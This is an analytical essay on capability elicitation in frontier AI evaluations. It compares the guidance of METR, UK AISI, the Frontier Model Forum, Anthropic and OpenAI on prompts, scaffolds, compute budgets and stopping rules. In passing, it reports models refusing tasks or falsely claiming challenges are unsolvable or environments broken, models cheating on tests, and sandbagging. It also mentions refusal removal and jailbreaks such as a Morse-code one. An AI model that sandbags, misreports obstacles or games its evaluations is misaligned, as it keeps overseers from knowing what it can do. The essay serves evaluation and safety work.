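- **Randomness.** Evaluators should record and justify the temperature and related settings. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because a provider processes several users' requests together.
- **Reasoning effort.** Higher effort generally improves results and costs more. Evaluators should choose a level that fits the purpose of the test and report it.
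- **Provider.** Two companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. One may accept less text at a time, or store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation).

Most of these instructions tell evaluators what to disclose but let them choose the settings. A team that tests at medium effort and one that tests at maximum effort can both comply if they report the setting and give a reason. Readers can then give less weight to the first team's score, but they can't tell what the model would have scored at maximum effort.

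Small teams also have to decide what to leave out. The Network leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing count as good practice, and which items an evaluator with limited resources should put first. A team with one engineer and two weeks will therefore have to decide for itself whether to prioritize more prompts, more trials or more transcript reading.

### The developer's score as a yardstick

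A model may do badly because of a fault in how it is run, such as a software bug or messages presented in the wrong format. Averages may not reveal this, so the Network advises evaluators to run their exploratory items, check that the results broadly match the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and investigate any substantial discrepancy.

This advice is useful for anyone new to the work, but the exploratory set is too small to reveal any but the worst faults. Suppose the developer reports 60% and the evaluator runs four questions once each. A working model would get at most one right about 18% of the time, which would look like a fault. If a fault cut the model's true success rate to 40%, it would still get two or more right about 52% of the time, and the evaluator would see nothing unusual. The check works best when a fault stops the model from answering at all, because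 a working model would fail all four questions less than 3% of the time. Evaluators could run the same comparison on the 150 tuning questions, where a 20-point drop would be obvious.

The comparison also treats the developer's result as the standard, which is a problem at any sample size. If the developer used mediocre prompts and scored 60% when 75% was possible, an outside team that also reaches 60% will see no discrepancy and may stop there. Both have then under-elicited the model, and their agreement makes the low figure look more reliable. If the developer instead reached 60% by taking the best of several attempts, an outside team that allows one attempt and scores 45% may waste days looking for a bug. The outside team needs to know the developer's settings to interpret either result.

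Many tests of dangerous capabilities have no published score to compare with. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that models don't learn them in training. When the developer has published a score, matching it is decent evidence that the set-up isn't badly broken, but weak evidence that the team has found the most the model can do.

### Turning transcript reading into a procedure

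The International Network tells evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or unusual runs, and refers them to a joint paper for the details. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, wrote it with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations. They divide the work as follows:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
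2. Collect the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs.
3. Explore the logs, by reading some of them and by searching automatically.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, a program that searches the logs for those signs.
6. Check the scanner's output against correct labels, usually from people.
7. Use the results, either to fix the test or in a statistical analysis.

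Their running example is an elicitation problem. They had a model attempt each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It did worse than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that the model sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway.

To see how common refusals were, the researchers searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples and found 99% accuracy across the four categories.

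While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned a challenge and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include models that give up on a supposedly unsolvable challenge. This choice matters because a model that stops trying may be avoiding the task, in which case a better prompt might help, or it may have reached the limit of its ability. METR's evaluators face the same decision whenever they call a failure spurious. Here the researchers still make the decision, but they write it into a definition that others can read, dispute and apply to thousands of transcripts. The paper includes the scanner's full code, so another team can run it without being skilled at spotting refusals.

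Dubois and colleagues also give better advice than METR's protocol on which transcripts to read. They recommend sampling successes as well as failures, especially successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. They also recommend looking at runs that hit a token limit, tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Their method draws partly on work in which CAISI caught models cheating, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. NIST advises evaluators to address cheating by closing loopholes in tasks, setting clear rules in prompts, and reviewing transcripts.

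The example has some flaws. One sentence identifies the scanner as GPT-5, but the next credits the accuracy figures to Sonnet 4. The authors also rewrote their definition and then compared the scanner with the same labelled set that had prompted the change, so a high score on that comparison would be less convincing than one on new transcripts. The International Network warns against the same mistake with prompts.

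High accuracy can also mislead when the behaviour is rare. The paper sensibly recommends choosing a labelled set with enough examples of every category. If half of the transcripts in that set are refusals, and the scanner classifies 99% of refusals and 99% of other transcripts correctly, then 99% of the transcripts it flags are refusals. But if only 100 of 10,000 transcripts are refusals, the same scanner will flag 99 refusals and 99 other transcripts, so half of its flags will be wrong. A team that wants to count refusals or remove them from a score has to correct for this or read the flagged transcripts.

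Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. They had trouble deciding how many transcripts to label and chose a quarter of their data because earlier researchers had done the same. They list the right sample size as an open question. They also don't know how much a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer, which matters for agents that work for hours.

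Once a scanner has found the refusals, the authors suggest rerunning those tasks or trying further elicitation. The evaluator then knows which runs to work on and roughly what went wrong in them, but still has to think of a prompt or scaffold that will get the model to try.

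## What do AI developers say they do?

Developers have advantages over METR and the government institutes when they test their own models. They hold the weights, know how they trained the model to use tools, and employ the people who trained it. They publish part of what they know in their safety frameworks, in reports from their industry body (the Frontier Model Forum), and in system cards, which describe the tests on a particular model. Most of this material is general. Anthropic (2023) gave specific numbers for elicitation in its first safety policy but later removed them.

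### The Forum's list of practices

The Frontier Model Forum based its April 2025 report mainly on the practices of its member companies. It presents them as a field-wide view and doesn't say which companies follow which elicitation practices. It left third-party assessments for later reports.

Most of the advice on elicitation concerns bottleneck assessments, in which a developer relies on the model failing at some skill that attackers need. The main instruction is to match the effort to the adversary, which means considering how much the relevant attackers would invest and which techniques they could obtain, then doing enough work to learn what they could achieve. A sophisticated group might be able to remove a model's safety training, while a less capable one would depend on common jailbreaks and easily available tools.

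The Forum's standard can require less work than METR's. An evaluator who is worried only about amateurs doesn't need to try everything a skilled rival team would. But the evaluator has to judge what amateurs can do, because the Forum gives no attacker profiles or budgets. A developer that underestimates its adversaries will stop too early and believe it has met the standard.

The Forum suggests that when a new model is only slightly better than the last one, developers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier assessments. It doesn't say how to project the gain, and the method can affect whether the new model is estimated to cross a threshold. Suppose elicitation raised the old model's score from 20% to 30%, the new model scores 34% without it, and the threshold is 50%. Adding the same 10 percentage points puts the new model at 44%, below the threshold, while multiplying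 its score by the same factor of 1.5 puts it at 51%, above the threshold. Both methods are risky if, as UK AISI found, elicitation techniques often transfer poorly between models.

The Forum also advises assessors to work closely with post-training teams, the staff who turn a newly trained model into a usable product. These teams know which elicitation approaches work and can help judge which of them an adversary could copy. The advice to work with them may be the most valuable on the list, but an outside team can't follow it without the developer's help. When METR tested o1, it didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, which a post-training team could presumably have told METR.

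Post-training staff may also want their model to be released. The Forum separately recommends an appropriate separation of duties between the people who develop a model and the people who assess it. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by letting post-training staff suggest techniques but not decide whether the results are good enough.

The Forum suggests possibly giving low-refusal models extra training in the capabilities that cause concern. A model that no longer refuses hacking tasks may still do them badly because it has had little training on them. The Forum doesn't say how much extra training to do or how rarely the model should refuse afterwards.

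Evaluators should then sort the remaining failures by how hard they are to fix. If a model fails to plan a laboratory procedure because the prompt left out the available equipment, the failure is easy to fix. If the model succeeds only with specialised software that a well-funded group could build, some adversaries might overcome the problem some of the time. If it gets the chemistry wrong with every prompt and tool, the limitation is probably fundamental. These categories are sensible, but a team that has tried only three prompts can easily mistake a fixable failure for a fundamental one. The Forum usefully warns that if a model's results vary a lot between similar tasks, the test itself may be at fault.

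Finally, developers should allow for techniques that don't exist yet. A developer can add a buffer to its result, or treat the assessment as valid for a limited time and then repeat it. An expiry date is easier to set than a buffer because the developer doesn't have to estimate how much future techniques will add. But an expiry date only helps if the developer can still restrict the model when a later test finds a problem. A company that has released a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to rely on the buffer.

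| Practice | Could an outside team do it from the text alone? | What the team would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Match effort to realistic adversaries | Partly | Attackers' likely skills and budgets |
| Work with the post-training team | No | Access to the developer's staff |
| Test a low-refusal model | Only if the weights are public | A training recipe, or a version from the developer |
| Sort failures by how fixable they are | Partly | A way to tell the categories apart |
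| Leave a margin for later techniques | Partly | The size of the buffer or an expiry date |
| Test a model very close to the one for release | Only after release | Early access from the developer |

All six practices are named without details of how to carry them out. Some developers hope to make the last practice easier by testing a snapshot of the model during training, then using automated measurements to check that the model doesn't change much afterwards. The Forum warns that these methods aren't reliable yet.

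### Comparing a new model with an old one

Developers can sometimes avoid estimating the elicitation gap. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is weaker than an older model that was already safe enough to release. The Forum advises developers to use techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting consistently on both models. If the elicitation gap is the same for both, the comparison is sound even though both scores are too low.

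The gap may be larger for a new kind of model, however, as it was for o1, which overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet only after METR adapted its scaffold. A developer that tested both models the same way could have concluded that o1 was safe because an older and supposedly stronger model was already in use. The Forum partly anticipates this problem, saying that models with new abilities, such as extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if they do worse on traditional benchmarks.

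Prompts can cause similar errors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices warns that small differences in wording can change scores a lot, and advises evaluators to use several kinds of prompt for each task, perhaps generated with software. It doesn't specify how many prompts to use, or whether to report the average score or the best. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's capabilities would want the best prompt, chosen on the development set, though the average would be more informative about ordinary use.

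### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security and safeguards when its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability, and to pause training if those measures weren't ready. An appendix explained how to test whether a model was close to being able to survive and copy itself without human help:

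- Each task should take an expert roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five as placeholders, including adding an administrator's page to web software and retraining an open model to insult anyone who asks its birthday.
- The model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. It reaches the warning level if it passes at least half of the tasks.
- Each attempt can use up to about $1,000 of computing, roughly the cost of an expert's time for eight hours. Testers should raise the limit to allow for known improvements that they haven't implemented yet.
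- Before the test, Anthropic trains the model on tasks "in the same vein as but not identical to" the test tasks, using methods that avoid refusals.
- A person reads the transcripts and summarises why the model failed. If the model keeps giving up early, for example, the team might change the scaffold.

Anthropic also counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost would make it so. For a model that cost $100 million to train, evaluators would have to consider what someone could achieve with less than $1 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting.

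Beth Barnes is the founder of METR, which advised Anthropic on the policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals. She singled out some of these rules in an online comment. Another commenter had written that Anthropic's threshold was more than 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Barnes basically agreed but said the details of the elicitation mattered: a 10% success rate counts as a pass, testers use about $1,000 of computing per task, and they do good scaffolding and fine-tuning on a development set. With weaker elicitation, a model could become more dangerous before it reached the threshold, so the case for safety depended partly on these details.

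Anthropic's text matches this description, with two small differences. The $1,000 is a maximum for each attempt rather than an amount testers must spend on each task. Anthropic also doesn't use the term "development set" or say how many practice tasks the model should have.

### How the one-in-ten rule works

Anthropic reasoned that if a model can do a task 10% of the time, someone can probably raise its success rate substantially without much trouble. The scoring rule therefore makes up for some of the elicitation that the testers haven't done.

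Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every attempt at each of the five tasks, and the attempts are independent. If that chance is *p*, the model passes a given task with probability

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

and reaches the warning level if it passes at least three of the five.

| Success rate on each attempt | Chance of passing a task | Chance of reaching the warning level |
|---|---|---|
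| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

METR's 2024 protocol, which averages success rates, would give the model in the middle row a score of 10% on these tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, the same model would probably trigger a warning, but about 23% of the time it would not, by chance. Using more tasks would make the result less random, and using more attempts per task would make the rule stricter.

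The test was also cheap. Ten attempts at five tasks could cost at most about $50,000 in computing, whereas METR allowed $2 million for an evaluation in 2024. METR's rule on computing budgets would have required at least $2,000 for the eight hours of work that Anthropic valued at $1,000.

Anthropic's rules specified how many attempts to allow, how much each could cost and what counted as a pass, but two teams following them could still get different results. Anthropic told testers to use the best elicitation techniques it knew of, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering, but gave few details of how to apply them. It also acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

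Anthropic also said that if its elicitation proved inadequate and it discovered that a deployed model could pass the tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected its safety buffer to prevent most such cases from becoming emergencies. The tests were supposed to trigger before a model became dangerous, with a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

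### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, replacing specifics such as the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer with more general requirements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Evaluators now had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and it didn't think the science was mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be.

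The one-in-ten rule and the $1,000 limit don't appear in the changelog. Both were part of the tests for autonomous replication, and in the same rewrite Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a section on elicitation. In it, the company committed to showing that its researchers "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model" when given enough resources to represent realistic attackers. Testers had to use models without safety mechanisms and consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to help it follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. A reviewer could check that this basic fine-tuning was done but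 would have to judge whether it was enough.

That version was more definite about when to test again. Anthropic would consider a new comprehensive assessment necessary once six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model hadn't changed. This made the Forum's general advice about limited validity more specific. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much the new methods added. It had previously tested every three months, but found that this pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones.

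Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Version 3.4 mentions elicitation only in its changelog.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a pass | One success in ten tries | No number | No number |
| Resources for elicitation | Up to about $1,000 per attempt, further work up to 1% of training cost | Enough to represent realistic attackers | Absent |
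| Fine-tuning | On similar but not identical tasks | At least basic fine-tuning | Absent |
| Refusals | Train the model to be as helpful as possible | Test without safety mechanisms | Absent |
| When to look again | Every three months, or after a large gain in capability | After six months of new techniques, or a large gain in capability | New Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic now relies on Risk Reports, in which it describes its evaluations and their results and argues for its view of the danger. In the policy, Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A Risk Report or system card can still describe the elicitation in detail, but readers will see the method only after Anthropic has used it, so they can't check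 whether the company followed its plan.

Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review these reports with very little removed. The reviewers must have significant expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and they could ask about elicitation that Anthropic didn't describe in public. But the policy guarantees a full review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important.

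Anthropic's reason for dropping the numbers is only partly convincing. A dollar limit goes out of date as prices fall and agents get better at using longer runs. But Anthropic already had a process for updating the policy, and had told testers in the 2023 version to raise the limit when they knew of improvements. The one-in-ten rule depends on how much easy improvement remains, not on prices, so a team that has already elicited a model thoroughly might reasonably require a higher success rate. Anthropic could have published a new number with that explanation.

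### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes elicitation partly as work still to be done. OpenAI says it is investing in "capability elicitation techniques" for possible dangers that don't yet meet its criteria for regular tracking, including sandbagging and a model's ability to work alone for long periods.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is correct, but a developer that wants to show a model is below a threshold still has to estimate the elicitation gap, meaning how much capability the elicitation missed. The commentary also notes that OpenAI doesn't discuss the details of its capability evaluations in the framework.

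OpenAI plans to combine "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources to run, with less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs to test them more often too. Frequent tests are good at detecting changes in a model but less useful for detecting under-elicitation, because a test that uses the same mediocre scaffold every week will underestimate the model in the same way each time.

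OpenAI has also used the framework when it was unsure of a model's limits. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it.

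This is a sensible way to deal with an uncertain elicitation gap, since a developer can take precautions without first proving that a model is dangerous. But it works only if the evaluators realise how uncertain they should be.

OpenAI's system cards can be more informative than its framework. The preview card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of reporting a single score. If a model scored 30% at low effort, 45% at medium, 50% at high and 51% at the maximum, readers could see that more reasoning probably wouldn't help much with that set-up. Scores of 30%, 38%, 46% and 54% would give them good reason to think that a larger budget could raise the result further. Varying reasoning effort tests only one family of elicitation technique, though, and a better scaffold or more fine-tuning could raise the scores at every effort level.

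### Reasons to promise less

Vague commitments are common across the industry. SaferAI is a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

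These totals cover much more than elicitation, including security and the role of company boards. The researchers also scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. The study came out in December 2025, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect its 2026 rewrite. But the researchers' main complaint also applies to the elicitation language. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their commitments.

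The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders need changelogs that explain each change to tell a weaker commitment from a legitimate update. Anthropic publishes one, so outsiders can follow what happened to the 1% figure and debate the explanation.

New laws have made the frameworks more important. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office frameworks that meet certain criteria. The SaferAI researchers also describe a California law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own.

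Such a fine makes a promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to ten attempts at every task clearly breaks its word if it makes nine, but it could defend almost any amount of work if it had only committed to matching the expected efforts of adversaries. Barnes had worried that public criticism could have a similar effect by rewarding the companies that said and did the least about safety. Barnes suggested that critics of one company's policy should also name the prominent companies that have none.

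Anthropic dropped its numbers in 2024, before California passed SB 53, so fines under that law can't explain the decision. The fines could still discourage Anthropic or anyone else from publishing new numbers. Anthropic now uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some methods private. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief on best practices that openness about evaluations can reveal dangerous information and let test questions leak into training data, and it suggests publishing some of the prompts and data while hiding the rest. Anthropic may remove trade secrets and information that threatens public safety from its Risk Reports. These are strong reasons to withhold the prompts from a bioweapons test or the details of a training method, but much weaker reasons to withhold how many attempts the model had,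 how much the company spent on elicitation or why it stopped, since none of that would help someone build a weapon.

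## Which practices are specified, which are left to judgment, and why?

The table below grades twelve practices in six of the documents described so far. As before, a practice is specified if two teams would apply it the same way, and named if the document leaves its application to judgment.

Some cells have a dash instead of a grade. UK AISI's post summarises a longer checklist, and the NIST column is based on descriptions of the draft in comments by Princeton University and The Box Commons. The full texts may therefore include practices missing from these accounts, and some of the "named" grades in those two columns may be too low. The Frontier Model Forum grades cover its advice on relative and bottleneck assessments, and the Anthropic grades cover the test for autonomous replication in its 2023 policy.

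| Practice | METR (2024) | UK AISI (2025) | NIST draft (2026) | International Network (2026) | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | Anthropic (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Specified | Named | – | Specified | Named | Named |
| Logging | Absent | Named | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
| Transcript review | Specified | – | – | Named | Absent | Specified |
| Compute budget | Specified | – | Named | Named | Named | Specified |
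| Repeated runs | Specified | – | Named | Named | Named | Specified |
| Prompt design | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Scaffold design | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Named | Named |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Named | – | – | Absent | Named | Named |
| Low-refusal model | Absent | – | – | Named | Named | Named |
| Classifying failures | Named | Named | – | Named | Named | Named |
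| Matching the threat actor | Named | Named | – | Absent | Named | Absent |
| When to stop | Named | Named | – | Absent | Named | Named |

Small differences in wording can change a practice's grade. METR tells evaluators to read every run that scored below the maximum, which is a rule. The International Network tells them to read transcripts, "particularly" those of failed or unusual runs, so one team could read five and another five hundred, and both would be following the guidance. The Network also lists what to log, including the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. METR needs transcripts for its own checks but has no rule about recording settings. The Network mentions scaffold design only to refer readers elsewhere, so that cell is marked absent.

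The table leaves out OpenAI's framework, which has little on individual practices, and Anthropic's later policies. In 2024, Anthropic dropped its figures for attempts and spending, so at least those two practices would no longer be graded "specified" in a column for its 2025 policy.

### What the grades show

Of the 60 cells, 43 are graded "named", 9 "specified" and 8 "absent". Evaluators who read all six documents would know what to work on, but would have to decide for themselves how to do most of it.

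One would expect the documents to specify hygiene most often and sufficiency least. They do specify hygiene most often, but in only 7 of the 20 graded cells for held-out data, logging, transcript review and repeated runs. None of the 20 graded cells for prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and low-refusal models is specified.

The expectation about sufficiency is harder to confirm. No document specifies when to stop, but none specifies any of those four techniques either. The absent grades don't separate the two convincingly, with one in the five graded cells for stopping and three in the 20 for technique.

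Two documents specify the compute budget. This is an exception to the expected pattern, in which technique is left to judgment, because a larger budget is a way of getting more out of a model. A reviewer can check all the specified practices against a log, for example by confirming that the model had ten tries or that no question was in both the tuning set and the evaluation set. Nobody has found a comparable measure for the quality of a prompt.

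The nine "specified" grades also come from few sources. Seven are from METR's protocol and the Anthropic policy that METR advised on, which date from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence that one group prefers exact rules than that the field agrees. The other two are from the Network and cover how to separate data and what to record. Neither the Network nor the Forum sets a figure for attempts or spending.

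### Three grades a reader could dispute

METR requires a compute budget for each task of at least twice the cost of human labour, but says in a footnote that evaluators needn't run the harder tasks for the full budget if the model is "obviously unlikely to succeed". METR's longest tasks typically take a person 128 hours, so at $100 an hour the budget for one of them would be at least $25,600. Two teams could both say they had followed the protocol even if one gave up after spending $2,000 and the other spent the whole amount.

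The practice is still graded "specified" because the exception covers only runs that look hopeless. A reader could argue that it should be graded "named" instead, because the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear on the longest tasks, where evaluators are most tempted to use the exception.

**Anthropic's rule on when to stop.** The grade is "named" because evaluators had to judge what someone could achieve by spending 1% of a model's training cost on further work. Anthropic didn't require them to spend the money, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same sum. There is a good argument for "specified", since this cut-off is the only figure in the six documents that limits how much further elicitation an evaluator has to consider.

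This cell affects the comparison between sufficiency (when to stop) and technique. If it were counted as specified, the documents would specify sufficiency once and technique never, so sufficiency would no longer be in last place.

In its post, UK AISI asks researchers to avoid data leakage but doesn't explain how, so its guidance on held-out data is graded "named". But the International Network refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for more detail on dividing data into three sets, so the full checklist probably contains a rule that would be graded "specified". That would strengthen the pattern for hygiene.

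### Why the gaps exist

A skill may be left out of written guidance because it is hard to put into words, commercially sensitive, hazardous to publish, or different for each model. These reasons would produce gaps in different rows of the table, so the grades help show how much of the missing guidance each reason explains.

#### Skill that is hard to put into words

UK AISI relies on shared norms for the creative parts of elicitation, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* assumes that the team already has experience. Both fit this explanation. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute asks for regular technical discussions, including about elicitation techniques, before and during testing with the company staff who know most about evaluating the model. These discussions would be less necessary if evaluators could learn everything from written guidance.

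This explanation fits how evaluators judge failures especially well. An experienced evaluator may quickly see that a model has misunderstood an error message and would succeed with a clearer one, but may struggle to list the signs they relied on. The explanation also fits how evaluators design prompts and scaffolds. In November 2024, UK AISI launched a bounty for new agent scaffolds, which suggests that it expected outsiders to think of designs its own staff hadn't.

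Tacit knowledge is a poor explanation for the lack of published fine-tuning recipes. Engineers have to specify the training examples, the number of passes through them and the other settings before training can start. Any team that has fine-tuned a model therefore already has a written recipe, even if nobody wrote down the reasons for its choices.

Evaluators can also share skill as code. METR did this with Triframe, and UK AISI and others did it with their scanner for refusals. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, links to open-source code and is meant for anyone from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation starting from nothing. Worked examples could help too, such as a series of prompts with the transcript that led to each change. UK AISI's internal records of its experiments may already contain material for such examples.

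#### Commercial secrets

A developer that gets more out of its model has a better product to sell, so the techniques that make an evaluation thorough are also valuable to competitors. OpenAI wrote a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold, so at least some of this knowledge can be written down, but the guide doesn't show that OpenAI had a commercial reason for sharing it privately.

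Secrecy probably isn't the main reason for the gaps. METR has no models to sell, yet its protocol is no more specific about prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning than the Forum's report. Confidentiality agreements could explain part of this, because METR and the government institutes learn some things from developers that they can't repeat. But they also have knowledge of their own, and METR has published some of it as code.

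Commercial secrecy probably matters most for details that depend on how a developer trained its model, such as tool formats. General advice on writing agent prompts would reveal much less.

#### Hazardous methods

*The Singapore Consensus*, which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, separates information that rivals have reason to share from information they may need to protect. For example, a company or country may want to warn others that a new system could help criminals around the world. The *Consensus* expresses more caution about sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities.

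Publishing a method helps attackers more than publishing a warning, because it shows them how to do something and not just that it is possible. The *Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. That method can be described in one sentence, so if evaluators had found it before release, they couldn't have included it in public guidance without giving it to everyone, at least until the developer had fixed the problem.

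This is a strong reason to withhold a working jailbreak, a set of training examples about dangerous biology, or the exact steps for removing a model's refusals, so it helps explain the rows on fine-tuning and low-refusal models. It doesn't explain why guidance on harmless tasks is just as vague. METR's tasks are mostly routine work such as programming and research, but its advice on prompts is no more detailed than the Forum's, which deals with biological weapons.

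Evaluators sometimes publicise hazardous methods, though they may leave out what an attacker would need. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The *Consensus* also calls for research into more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities. If that research succeeds, the new methods will be more useful to evaluators but also more dangerous to publish, which will strengthen the case for sharing some methods only with trusted evaluators.

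#### Methods that change with each model

METR explains that evaluators who work interactively with a particular model can adapt the test to its strengths and weaknesses. It is harder to write a general evaluation in advance and specify how to interpret the results. Any written recipe has the same difficulty. For example, METR changed its scaffold for o1 and DeepSeek-V3.

This probably best explains the gaps in prompt and scaffold design, and it can affect numerical rules too. In 2024, METR thought agents rarely made good use of much larger compute budgets. By 2026, UK AISI had found that raising compute limits changed agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

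Advice that will go out of date is still worth including, with a date on it. METR's version numbers serve the same purpose. A page listing what worked on one model in one month would help an outside team testing the same model, and might help with its immediate successor. It would also show readers which techniques had stopped working.

#### The missing stopping rule

None of these four reasons does much to explain why the documents don't specify when to stop. A stopping rule can fit in one sentence without revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker. It can also refer to the team's own progress instead of the features of any model, so a rule such as "Stop when ten serious revisions in a row have gained less than one percentage point" would still apply to next year's models.

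A more likely reason is that nobody knows what the rule should be. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at UK AISI, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. To choose a sensible limit, evaluators would need records of how scores rose with effort on many earlier models, and without those records a limit of ten revisions is a guess. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its numerical safety buffer.

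Attackers' skills and budgets are a mixed case. Evaluators may not have enough evidence to describe a typical amateur, and governments may base their profiles of well-funded groups on intelligence they can't publish.

### The case for leaving room for judgment

The Frontier Model Forum holds that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be equally valid. One argument for this flexibility is that fixed numbers become outdated, and not always in the same direction. If the price of computing falls by 90%, a $1,000 limit buys ten times as much work, while a limit of 32 million tokens allows the same amount as before, even if newer models could make good use of more. METR's rule about labour costs depends on wages as well as the price of computing. None of these limits tracks the point at which more computing stops helping, but an evaluator who is free to raise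 the limit can look for it.

A fixed procedure can also be wrong for a test's purpose. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends different approaches for different questions. A standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models. To find out what the best models can do, evaluators have to use leading products such as Claude Code, which makes results somewhat less reproducible. Adapting the scaffold to each model also risks overfitting it to the test. Requiring everyone to use the same scaffold would make rankings fairer but estimates of models' maximum capabilities less accurate.

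The most serious objection to fixed recipes is that people can game them. The invented recipe in the first section let a team stop if five revisions in a row failed to raise the development score by one percentage point. A developer that wanted a low score could make five trivial edits, such as moving a comma, and then stop, having followed the recipe exactly.

METR had a related concern about thresholds that depend on whether a model succeeds at least once. Chance strongly affects such results, which gives people more room to repeat the evaluation until they get the answer they want. Anthropic's one-in-ten rule has this weakness. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 77% chance of reaching the warning level, so a developer who ran the whole test up to five times would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one result below it (1 − 0.77⁵).

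*The Singapore Consensus* accordingly recommends keeping evaluation resources secure and maintaining them over time, to make it harder for developers to game them.

### The reply: nobody can check unstated judgment

Gaming a rule may be easy, but it is easier to detect than a lack of effort when there is no rule. The developer that moved five commas would have a log showing that its revisions were trivial, and a reviewer could object. If it had promised only "appropriate" elicitation and kept no log, it could do equally little work and the reviewer would have no evidence of it.

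Vague guidance doesn't offer much protection against gaming either. METR didn't consider keeping test tasks secret an especially high priority, because a developer could get a low score without knowing the tasks, just by making little effort. The main exception METR identified is a developer training a model to fail the specific test tasks. Elicitation wouldn't undo that training, so secrecy would help. But this exception only supports hiding the tasks, and a team could do that while still disclosing how much elicitation it did.

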